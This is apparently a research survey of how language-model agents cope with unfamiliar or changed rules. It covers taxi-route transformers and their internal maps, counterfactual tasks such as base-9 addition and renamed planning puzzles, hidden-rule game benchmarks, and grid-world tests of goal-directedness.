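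Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, found a similar gap. Agents had to identify the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it was given results from controlled experiments, which vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. When it had to design its own experiments, it usually ran no controlled ones. Across thirteen models, 94.5% of the errors that Liu and colleagues could attribute arose before the final step, drawing a conclusion.

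Current models are good at using the results of experiments but much worse at choosing which experiments to run. Lampinen's agents had to generalise the first skill, while Lampinen's expert had reduced the second to a fixed routine. Liu and colleagues also tried supplying a routine, in the form of a written five-step procedure. With it, three models that had run no controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task, but their accuracy rose only to 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without instructions. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability. That seems a little strong, since two of the instructed models did better than two others that experimented unprompted and scored 60% and 53%.

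Imitation can therefore teach an agent more than rules such as "if A fails, try B". An agent can also learn from people how to find out what to do, which may still help when none of the solutions it has learned work.

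## Taxi-route models that meet detours

Nobody can list everything in the training text of a commercial language model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch only on taxi routes through Manhattan. They generated every route themselves, so we can tell which situations were in a model's training data.

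### Three sets of routes

The models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, but they are trained on routes rather than sentences. Each example names a starting intersection and a destination, then lists the moves between them as compass directions, such as north or south-west, followed by an end marker. The model learns to predict the next direction. The training data doesn't include a street map or the taxi's location after each move.

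Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of trips from New York's taxi records for early 2014 and placed them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The records don't include routes, so the team generated three sets of training data. The first uses the shortest route for each trip (2.9 million routes). For the second, called noisy shortest paths, they lengthened the streets at random, as traffic might, and found the shortest routes on fifty such maps (31 million). The third consists of random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns (91 million). The point where a walk stops counts as its destination.

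Random walks aren't aimed at a destination, but a walk that ended at a given intersection will usually have drifted toward it, and a model has to learn that drift to predict such walks well. Vafa and colleagues tested the models on pairs of start and destination that weren't in the training data, and counted a route as valid if every turn was legal and it ended at the destination. All three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the random-walk model did so 99% of the time. So a model can learn to reach destinations from routes that weren't aimed at any. The shortest-path model looked even more capable, since 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

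### Forced turns

At each step of the detour test, the experimenters had a set probability of replacing the model's turn with another legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. For random detours, they chose the replacement at random, and for adversarial detours, they used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. They always left a route of fewer than 100 steps to the destination. The table shows the share of rides that were valid.

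| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
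| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-path model's success rate fell from 99% to 69% when the experimenters replaced only 1% of its turns. The routes in its training data average about 38 turns, so at this rate only about 32% of rides would meet at least one detour (1 − 0.99^38), and most of those would meet just one. Since 31% of rides failed, a single detour was apparently nearly always enough to make a ride fail. The standard error is five percentage points, so this is a rough estimate.

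Detours are new to the shortest-path model in a fairly strict sense, because its training routes contain no wasted turns. The random-walk model was trained on routes made of random legal turns, which already include detours, so its robustness to them doesn't show that it could handle a kind of disturbance absent from its training.

Model size and amount of training don't seem to explain why the random-walk model handles detours better. It has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 4.7 billion tokens, while the shortest-path model has 89 million parameters and learned from 120 million tokens. But the model trained on noisy shortest paths also has 1.5 billion parameters, and it had more training in total than the random-walk model because it went through its 1.7 billion tokens five times. It was just as fragile as the shortest-path model despite learning from ten times as many routes, so more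 variety among efficient routes evidently didn't help. Of the three training sets, only the random walks included taxis that head the wrong way and then carry on from wherever they are.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, using two models that another team had trained. When they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, a model trained on championship games produced fully legal games 5% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on randomly generated games. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests random play shows a model the full range of possible moves, including bad ones champions would avoid. This fits the finding that learners did better when they copied maze players who couldn't see the whole maze.

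Later work suggests that better training methods can't easily make up for narrow routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new model on the shortest paths for thirty passes, and again 69% of rides were valid with 1% random detours. Their best alternative, which trains the model to predict several turns ahead and checks its internal states along the way, reached 73%. Better training helped more with random walks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on random walks for six passes instead of one, and 85% of rides were valid even with 75% random detours. When they also trained a model to predict its own next internal state, 95% were valid.

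### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues blamed the failures on the models' picture of the city. To show that picture, they had each model produce 6,400 routes and wrote a program that drew the map these routes implied. The program kept every intersection in its true place and drew the real streets that legal routes used. If a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a new street, choosing the one that allowed as many of the route's following turns as possible.

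The map drawn from the random-walk model's routes had streets whose directions didn't match their labels and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. A second map was drawn from routes on the true map, with some directions changed at random so that errors were as common as in the model's routes. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors couldn't just be random mistakes in otherwise correct routes.

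Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. If two sequences of turns lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sampled continuations after one sequence and checked whether the model still gave every step a probability above 1% after the other. The random-walk model passed this test, which they call sequence compression, in 50% of the sampled cases, and the shortest-path model in only 10%. They concluded that all three models were very far from having recovered the real street map.

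However, a model with a perfect map could also produce the flyovers if it lost track of the taxi's position. If its estimate is two blocks off, it chooses a turn that is legal two blocks away, and the program draws a street that doesn't exist. Changing directions at random doesn't reproduce this problem, because it creates isolated errors, while a model that has lost its position makes a run of related ones. It is therefore hard to tell from the routes alone whether a model has a bad map or tracks its position poorly.

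### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model to find out which explanation was right. The model is a transformer with 48 layers, each of which produces 1,600 numbers, called activations, for every token. For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave a characteristic direction in activation space. On new rides, the best-matching direction correctly identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

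A map also needs streets, so the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection into the model, gave the model a legal turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

A network can encode information without using it, so the researchers also changed the position encoded in the model's activations and checked which turn it chose. They picked two intersections, each one move from the same destination but requiring different turns. While the taxi was at the first, they removed that intersection's activation direction and added the second's. If the model uses this information, it should now choose the correct turn for the second intersection. It did so in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections. In a set of 200 trials, the edit produced that turn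 93% of the time, compared with 8% when random intersections were inserted.

The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a signal for the direction from the taxi to its destination. To find it, they sorted moments from many rides into 16 bins according to the bearing θ_b of the destination, averaged the activations in each bin to get μ_b, and combined the averages into two axes:

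v_cos = Σ_b cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ_b sin(θ_b) μ_b.

The estimated bearing is the angle whose cosine and sine are proportional to h·v_cos and h·v_sin, where h is the list of activations at some moment, with the average subtracted. On new rides, this estimate was off by a median of 18.1°.

Setting the compass to a chosen bearing at every step made the taxi go that way, also with a median deviation of 18.1° over twelve moves. Removing the compass cut the success rate from 94% to 23% on trips that began 18 to 32 moves from the destination, although more than 99% of the moves remained legal. Removing two random axes instead had almost no effect. So the model has separate means of choosing legal turns and finding the way to the destination, and a test that only counts valid rides can't distinguish between the two.

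### Getting lost late in a ride

Beckmann and colleagues think the model takes illegal turns despite its good map because its representations of intersections are crowded together. The model represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space of only 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation among those directions lies in just 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which is known as superposition, and activity for one intersection partly activates others. This does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong. When that signal weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model chooses a turn that is legal there, even if it is illegal at the true position.

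Many of these mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the model places the taxi at the wrong intersection, it may still choose a turn that exists at the correct one. The model also estimates its position partly from its earlier estimates, which helps it recover.

The signal becomes especially weak when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such moments make up only 0.1% of moments in ordinary rides like those in training. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the kind of rides used to draw the map, these moments made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn. Those rides had a median of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9 in training.

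Beckmann and colleagues ran 10,000 taxi rides with adversarial detours at a rate of 75%. Each detour forced the model to take the turn it ranked lowest. The model stopped at the destination in 63.6% of the rides, took an illegal turn in 25.6%, and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%. Vafa and colleagues had reported 51% success, but their standard error implies that they ran only about a hundred rides. Forced turns didn't weaken the position signal any more than turns the model chose. But the forced turns nearly always led away from the destination, so after 60 moves the taxi was typically still about 30 moves away.

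To test this explanation, the experimenters strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. Success with adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the share of map-drawing rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This is good evidence that weak position signals cause some of the failures, and that the model sometimes loses its place on a map it could otherwise use. But the change fixed only about a quarter of the failed detour rides, and the experimenters had to supply the true position from outside.

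They respond similarly to the test that uses two routes to the same place. The activations at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures appeared later, as the continuations grew long. For the same routes, the score was 0.98 with a nearby destination and 0.17 with a very distant one.

### The shortest-path model

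I think the reanalysis of the random-walk model is convincing on its main point, that failing a perturbation test doesn't show that a model lacks a map. A quarter of the adversarial rides broke the rules of the road even though the model represented nearly every intersection and most streets correctly. Someone looking only at the model's behaviour could easily have mistaken poor tracking for ignorance of the city.

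This defence does not cover the other two models, which a few detours ruined. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly for a given turn | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections where changing the position usually changes the turn | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
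| Median error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with 75% adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path model can head in the right direction but has only a weak grasp of the street layout. Crowding late in a ride can't easily explain its failures either, because one wrong turn on a trip of about 38 turns doesn't leave a taxi 60 moves into a ride with 20 still to go. More likely, the model learned to track its position along efficient routes but couldn't do so reliably once it left them. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems roughly right for this model, even if it was too negative about the random-walk model.

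How weak the map looks depends partly on the method used to find it. Vafa and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the shortest-path model's activations, and it identified the current intersection 91% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues got a similar figure with their own classifier, compared with 54% using averages. But when they edited the position along the classifier's directions, the taxi changed its turn correctly in only 20.5% of trials, versus 35.5% with the averages. So the model holds information about its position on ordinary rides, but it's much harder to show that it uses this information to choose turns.

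Beckmann and colleagues trained a random-walk model and measured it along the way. After 1,500 updates, its compass was off by about 25° and it had the complete set of legal turns right for 87% of intersections, but they could reliably read its position at only 8.8% of them. It completed 4% of the detour rides. After 300,000 updates, the compass was only a little better, at 18°, but they could reliably read the position at 99.6% of intersections, and the model completed 77% of the detour rides. This was a single training run, and other things improved along with the position signal, but it suggests that a sense of direction helps little with detours when the model lacks a reliable position signal.

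Even for the random-walk model, the evidence that the model has a map is stronger than the evidence that it plans with one. The experiments show that it uses its position to identify legal turns and the compass to choose among them. The street connections probably help it update its position after each move. The model could do all this without looking several streets ahead and comparing routes, much as a driver could get around with a compass and a list of the legal turns at each corner.

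### Steering by compass as control

The compass seems to provide online control, if that means adjusting actions during a task in response to what has happened. After a forced turn, the model updates the taxi's position, which changes the bearing of the destination, and the next turn reflects the new bearing. This is persistence like the torpedo's, and the experiments with the compass show which signal produces it.

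This control is limited because the model's only feedback is its own record of turns. It has to infer the taxi's position from that record, whereas a torpedo that homes on sound keeps receiving signals from the ship. If an experimenter recorded a turn as north when the taxi had gone east, the model could not detect the error, and it would base all its later turns on the wrong position.

The marble in the bowl also responds afresh to the slope at each point, but one can give the taxi any destination, and the same signal then guides it there. However, the compass gives the straight-line direction, so a taxi that followed it rigidly could get stuck in a dead end, much as the marble gets stuck behind a barrier. The random-walk model probably avoids this because it wanders. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, its successful rides were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest route. If that ratio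 held at every distance, its plasticity on Lee and McShea's measure would be about 0.27.

Beckmann and colleagues found another direction in the activations that controls this wandering. They pushed the activations along it and cut the average route to 1.26 times the length of the shortest one, which would raise the plasticity to about 0.79, but the share of rides that ended at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%.

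The shortest-path model shows that control of this kind needn't make behaviour robust. It has a compass too, and steering the compass changes its course, but it fails almost every time when detours are frequent. An experimenter who found the compass first might have predicted that the model would handle detours well.

Knowing that the random-walk model has a compass also doesn't tell us where its routes come from. The model learned its compass, its legal turns and its streets in training, and during a ride it chooses among familiar turns based on its position after the last one. This is feedback-guided selection, even when the complete sequence of turns is new. The detour test can't show much more than this, because it never closes a street. A taxi forced off a road can take the same road a moment later, so the test doesn't check whether the model can detect that something it learned in training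 no longer holds.

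## Familiar tasks with changed or hidden rules

An experimenter can change one rule of a familiar task to test whether a model copes when something it learned is no longer true. The task still requires the same kind of reasoning, but answers remembered from training are now wrong. Such a task is a counterfactual environment, one whose rules differ from those in the world or in the training text.

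*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of rules for answering it. An ordinary test gives the model new questions under the usual rules, while a counterfactual test changes the rules. If the task is about equally hard under both sets of rules, a drop in accuracy shows how much the model's skill depended on the usual ones.

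### Adding in base 9

Wu and colleagues use the sum 27 + 62 as an example. In base 10 the answer is 89. In base 9 it is 100, because each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 10 in base 9, so the 0 stays and the 1 carries. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which gives 100. In base 10, the two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9², which is 100 in base 9.

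A model that recalls the familiar sum will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9. An answer of 90 suggests that the model carried correctly in the first column but used base 10 in the second. An answer of 108 suggests that it added in base 10 and then converted 89 into base 9 (81 + 8).

A correct answer is harder to interpret. The model may have added the columns in base 9, or it may have converted the numbers to 25 and 56, recalled that they make 81, and converted back. The second method relies on a memorised sum, but the model still had to take the new rule into account. Some sums can't show whether the model followed the rule, because the answer looks the same in both bases if no column carries, as in 12 + 34 = 46. About 24% of random pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers are like this, so a model that ignored the rule would still get them right.

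### Results from 2023

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven tasks, each with a usual and a changed version. In the changed chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether an opening was legal. In the changed programming task, the model had to use a made-up version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

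A model could fail these tasks just because it had misunderstood or overlooked the new rule. To check for this, the experimenters added easy questions about the rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did consistently worse under the changed rules. For some models, arithmetic accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, although part of that drop may be because they didn't understand the new base.

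The models mostly did better than chance under the changed rules, so they weren't merely reciting. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

The best evidence for reciting is that the models handled common variants better than rare ones. All four did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. GPT-4 handled retuned guitars best when the new tuning was a popular one. Worked examples improved GPT-4's arithmetic, but the benefit was levelling off by sixteen examples, and a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

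### Renaming a puzzle

An experimenter can also keep all the rules and change only the words. Blocksworld is a classic puzzle in which the solver moves one block at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the actions and relations misleading or random names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the renaming is meant to show whether models reason abstractly or rely on what the names mean.

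GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 small puzzles with the original names, 4% with misleading names and 2% with random ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that no ordinary language model reached 5% on the version with misleading names. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every puzzle in about a quarter of a second. When the prompt gave GPT-4 the translation back to the original names, its score rose only to 10%, so decoding the names was apparently not its main problem.

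They also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the puzzles with the original names, 52.8% with misleading ones and 37.3% with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop, from 94% to 52%, on a second kind of puzzle.

Later reasoning models have produced different results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight kinds of planning problem, some with hundreds of blocks, before and after replacing every name with a random string. The table compares the results with the earlier ones. The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original task minus the success rate on the changed one, in percentage points.

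| Solver | Tasks and new names | Original names | New names | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Small Blocksworld, misleading | 34.3% | 4.3% | 30.0 |
| o1-preview | Small Blocksworld, misleading | 97.8% | 52.8% | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Eight kinds, random | 5.6% | 0% | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Eight kinds, random | 43.6% | 25.8% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | Eight kinds, random | 56.9% | 42.2% | 14.7 |
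| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Eight kinds, random | 68.1% | 64.2% | 3.9 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | Eight kinds, random | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0 |

The gap is misleading on its own. GPT-4.1's gap is nearly as small as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but only because it solved so few tasks before the renaming and none after it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all of a high score and nearly matched the planning program, although it produced much more written reasoning to do so. The original tests are also becoming too easy for some models. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% across four sets of *PlanBench* tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld.

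Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of disguised puzzle from their structure, such as Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, and never recognised the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the high score, though, because the model solved seven fewer tasks after the renaming in each group, out of 104 in the group it recognised and 141 in the other.

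### Why renaming isn't a change of rules

If a solver can translate a renamed puzzle back into the original terms, it can reuse everything it has learned about the puzzle. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts all the blocks on the table and then builds the required stacks, a well-known method that works whatever the blocks and moves are called. So success on a renamed puzzle is good evidence that a model doesn't depend on particular words, but the model may still be using a learned method.

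Changing a rule can make the learned method itself fail. In the card game SET, a player looks for three cards that are all the same or all different in each of colour, shape, shading and number. Wu and colleagues changed the rule for number so that exactly two of the three cards had to match in number. No list of translations turns this version into the original game, because different groups of cards are now valid.

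Some changes are harder to classify. Wu and colleagues rewrote logic problems so that their premises were false, for example by replacing dogs with headphones. They point out that a model could swap the dogs back in and recall the original answer. They treat a new number base as a deeper change. A new base changes the rules for handling digits, which are what a model would have memorised from worked sums, even though the quantities written as 25 and 56 in base 10 have the same total in any base.

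### Rules that change without notice

In these tasks the prompt states the new rule. If the prompt leaves it out, the agent also has to notice that its expectations are wrong, which is closer to what happens when a file moves or a website works in an unusual way. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, let GPT-4.1 explore websites before it received any tasks and gave it notes on what its actions had done. Its success rate on 48 multi-site tasks rose from 2% to 23%. Some of its earlier failures therefore came from not knowing how the sites would respond.

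*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when a rule they have just discovered stops holding. Each agent has an invented job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. It sees cases described by eight measurements and chooses one of four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines the best response by combining only some of the measurements in one of four ways, such as adding them up or going by the weakest one. The agent knows the four possible ways but not which one applies.

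The agent works through twelve batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it can invent up to sixteen cases and see how well every response would do. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new measurement replaces one that used to matter, and another measurement starts to push the decision in the opposite direction.

Scores run from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones. Among eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53, while the three smallest models scored between 8 and 21. The six models that had learned something useful before the rule changed lost an average of 27 points in the first batch afterward. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. They had about as many batches to learn the second rule as the first, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the remaining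 gap.

When Wang and colleagues asked the agents to describe the rule, the agents were better at spotting a new measurement than at noticing that an old one now had the opposite effect. In 36% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agents described the rule identically before and after the change. They had learned the outdated rule from their own experiments rather than from training, so an agent can discover a rule by experimenting and then apply it as inflexibly as one it had memorised.

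Some of the difficulty came from the harness, which deleted completed cases from the context and kept only their payoffs and the agent's own experiments. When the harness kept the completed cases too, scores rose by an average of 9.4 points. Keeping the rule fixed throughout raised them by 6.2 points. Making agents run more experiments raised the average number of different experiments from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. As in the causal puzzles described earlier, agents seem better at using evidence than at choosing which evidence to collect.

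### Learning a game by playing it

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains twenty text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. A player who relies on common sense will therefore do badly until they learn from the results. Li and colleagues used text because scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, also depend on how well a model processes images.

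Agents played each game five times, or ten times if it was especially hard, in three separate trials. Eleven models used the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score, 80.1 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 76.2. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest, 34.0. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best student in each game averaged 84.3, and the best five averaged 75.1.

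This comparison favours the students because it uses the best of more than twenty people in each game but averages a model's score over all three of its trials. Averaged over all episodes, Opus 5.5 scored 61.0 and the best students 53.5. The students varied their approach more, however. After a worse episode, the top three set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

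The agents improved more when the harness kept a record of earlier episodes. Li and colleagues ran Kimi K3 with a simple harness that erased each episode before the next, and its score rose by 0.4 points per episode. When the harness kept the full record, the score rose by 4.7 points per episode. Claude Opus 5 got slightly worse without the record and gained 2.9 points per episode with it. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so most of this improvement must have come from experience in the game rather than from rules the model had already learned.

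In a test similar to renaming, Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout between episodes but kept the rules the same, and compared the results with repeated play of an identical game. Seven of nine agents learned more slowly when the surroundings changed. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per episode, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Some agents chose the same menu position as before, even though the menu had changed.

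In a game that never changes, an agent can improve by repeating the moves that worked last time. Changing the layout takes away that option, so comparing the two conditions shows how much of the agent's progress may have come from repetition. Slower learning in the changed game doesn't by itself show that these agents failed to understand the rules. In one run, Opus 5 applied a rule about what bosses like to bosses it hadn't met, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Sonnet 5 still responded to feedback, but it carried less over from earlier episodes.

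Scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average peak score of 57.0 in the shared harness and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. A low score may therefore reflect poor record-keeping or clumsy tools as much as the model's ability to learn.

### A grid with shifting dynamics

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines hidden rules with several kinds of change. An agent must collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, while seeing only a five-by-five window that sometimes shows the wrong tile. Some tiles follow a rule that the agent doesn't know. If the agent's energy is high, touching one of these tiles produces a key half the time, but if its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard.

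Conditions also change every 25 steps, which can make moves less reliable or increase the energy they use, and every 50 steps the agent may be moved to another part of the grid. At step 100, the agent's own abilities change. For example, its moves may fail more often, or looking around may use more energy. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran five models on 50 grids of each size. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 50% of the smallest grids and 38% of the largest, while GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 48% to 26%. Qwen3, which ran without extended reasoning, succeeded once in 150 attempts.

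These figures are weaker evidence about adaptation than the design might suggest. Successful runs by the four stronger models averaged between 23 and 85 steps, depending on the model and the grid, so most of these runs probably ended before the agent's abilities changed. The main results also compare the models only with one another, and even a perfect player can fail through bad luck. The standard map contains two keys, so the agent usually has to get the third from a rule tile or a tile it hasn't uncovered. If its only sources were two rule tiles, an agent that knew the rule would still fail a quarter of the time. Without knowing the best achievable score, it's hard to tell how much of the 50% failure rate comes from poor adaptation.

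### Whether changed rules are simply harder

Most people would also add more slowly and less accurately in base 9, even though they understand addition. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but expect them to manage with enough time to think and correct themselves. They didn't test this, so a drop in a model's score could reflect ordinary difficulty or lack of practice rather than recitation.

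The models did better in base 16 than in base 9, although base 16 needs six extra digits and a much larger table of sums. Practice explains this better than difficulty alone, because base 16 is common in programming. However, programmers are presumably better at base 16 for the same reason. The result shows that the models' skill depended on how common the rule was, but it doesn't rule out a general method, which could also need practice.

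The renamed puzzles match the originals in difficulty much better, since the planning program gets the same score with either set of names. Rotating or reflecting a map has a similar advantage. But renaming may still make a puzzle harder for a solver that reads the names, even when the formal difficulty is unchanged. People, for example, might well struggle with a puzzle made of random strings, because meaningful names help them keep track of what they are doing.

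Comprehension checks help show whether a model failed a task because it misunderstood the changed rule. If a model can say which number follows 18 in base 9 but gets a base-9 sum wrong, it hasn't simply missed the instruction, though it may still have trouble applying the rule repeatedly. But a check can require some of the same skill as the task, as Wu and colleagues admit about their programming questions, so a model that fails one may have misunderstood the rule or may lack the skill.

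A direct comparison of how people and models adapt would test both on the same task with familiar and unfamiliar rules, and measure how much each group's scores differ between the two versions. *Learn2Play Bench* reports human scores on the unfamiliar games, but no matching scores on versions with familiar rules. It shows that some people can learn such games quickly, and that the strongest agents now reach similar peak scores.

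*AdaExploreBench* avoids part of the problem by comparing an agent's scores on two rules of the same general kind, both of which the agent had to discover. The second rule isn't obviously rarer or harder than the first, so the lasting drop in scores is better evidence that the agent has trouble giving up an old rule. People might have the same trouble, but the human participants in that study only judged whether the scenarios were realistic, so we can't infer from their ratings how quickly people would have noticed the change.

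## A grid-world agent and a key it does not need

An experimenter can also keep a task's rules the same but make one familiar step pointless. An agent that has learned to collect keys because they usually open doors may keep collecting them where there are no doors. If it instead chose each step because it helped reach the goal, it should ignore a useless key, at least when fetching it takes extra steps.

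### Grids with a known best route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, move through square grids made of text characters. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model received the whole grid before every move and answered with up, down, left or right. Because nothing is hidden, a standard search program can find the best moves from any cell.

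The grids came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from an empty room to a maze without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs on 300 grids. A run failed if the agent hadn't arrived within 1.5 times the number of moves in the shortest route.

Their main measure, per-action accuracy, is the share of moves in a run that were the best available from where the agent then stood:

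Acc = (1/T) · Σ_t 1[a_t ∈ π*(s_t)],

where T is the number of moves, a_t is the move at step t, and π*(s_t) is the set of best moves from cell s_t. The bracket counts 1 if the move is in that set and 0 if it isn't. If the shortest route takes 20 moves and the agent twice steps away from the goal, it needs 24 moves, of which 22 are correct, so its accuracy is 92%.

Accuracy averaged 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% in empty rooms and 66.6% in mazes, but part of that drop comes from the measure. In an empty room with the goal up and to the left, two of the four moves are correct, so random moves score 50%. In a maze without loops, only one move is correct, so random moves score 25%. Correcting for chance, as Lee and McShea do for persistence, turns the 66.6% into about 0.55.

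### Rotating and reflecting the grid

Arghal and colleagues then changed each grid in four ways that preserve its size, wall density and shortest route length. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (exchanged its rows and columns), and swapped the agent's start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to success or accuracy. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large if the change had no effect, ranged from 0.18 to 0.95.

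The researchers conclude that incidental features of the grids don't drive the agent's behaviour. They may be right, but failing to find a difference between the two conditions doesn't prove that they are equivalent. To show equivalence, an experimenter would have to choose the largest difference that counts as negligible, say two percentage points, and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

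The comparison could also miss some biases altogether. Suppose an agent is good at moving right and bad at moving left. Mirroring a grid makes it do worse if the goal was on the right and better if the goal was on the left. If the random grids favour neither side, the gains and losses cancel out. One could detect this bias by checking whether the agent's score on a grid changes more after mirroring than between two sets of runs on the same grid.

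A rotated grid, like a renamed puzzle, leaves every learned method usable. It even keeps the notation, and a change of notation can greatly affect performance. *SpatialBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on 5 × 5 mazes fell from 86% to 34% when the mazes appeared as visual grids instead of a tokenised description.

### Taking away the door

For the tests with a key, the researchers used simple grids and allowed the agent 30 moves. The agent picks up the key by stepping on the key's cell, and a door acts as a wall until the agent has the key. One grid has a key and a door that blocks the way to the goal, and another has a key but no door. A third has two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The researchers also ran this third grid without the key.

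| Grid | Reached the goal | Per-action accuracy | Took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two equal paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two equal paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | n/a |

When a door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal, so it can carry out a plan with a necessary intermediate step. With the door removed, it still took the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

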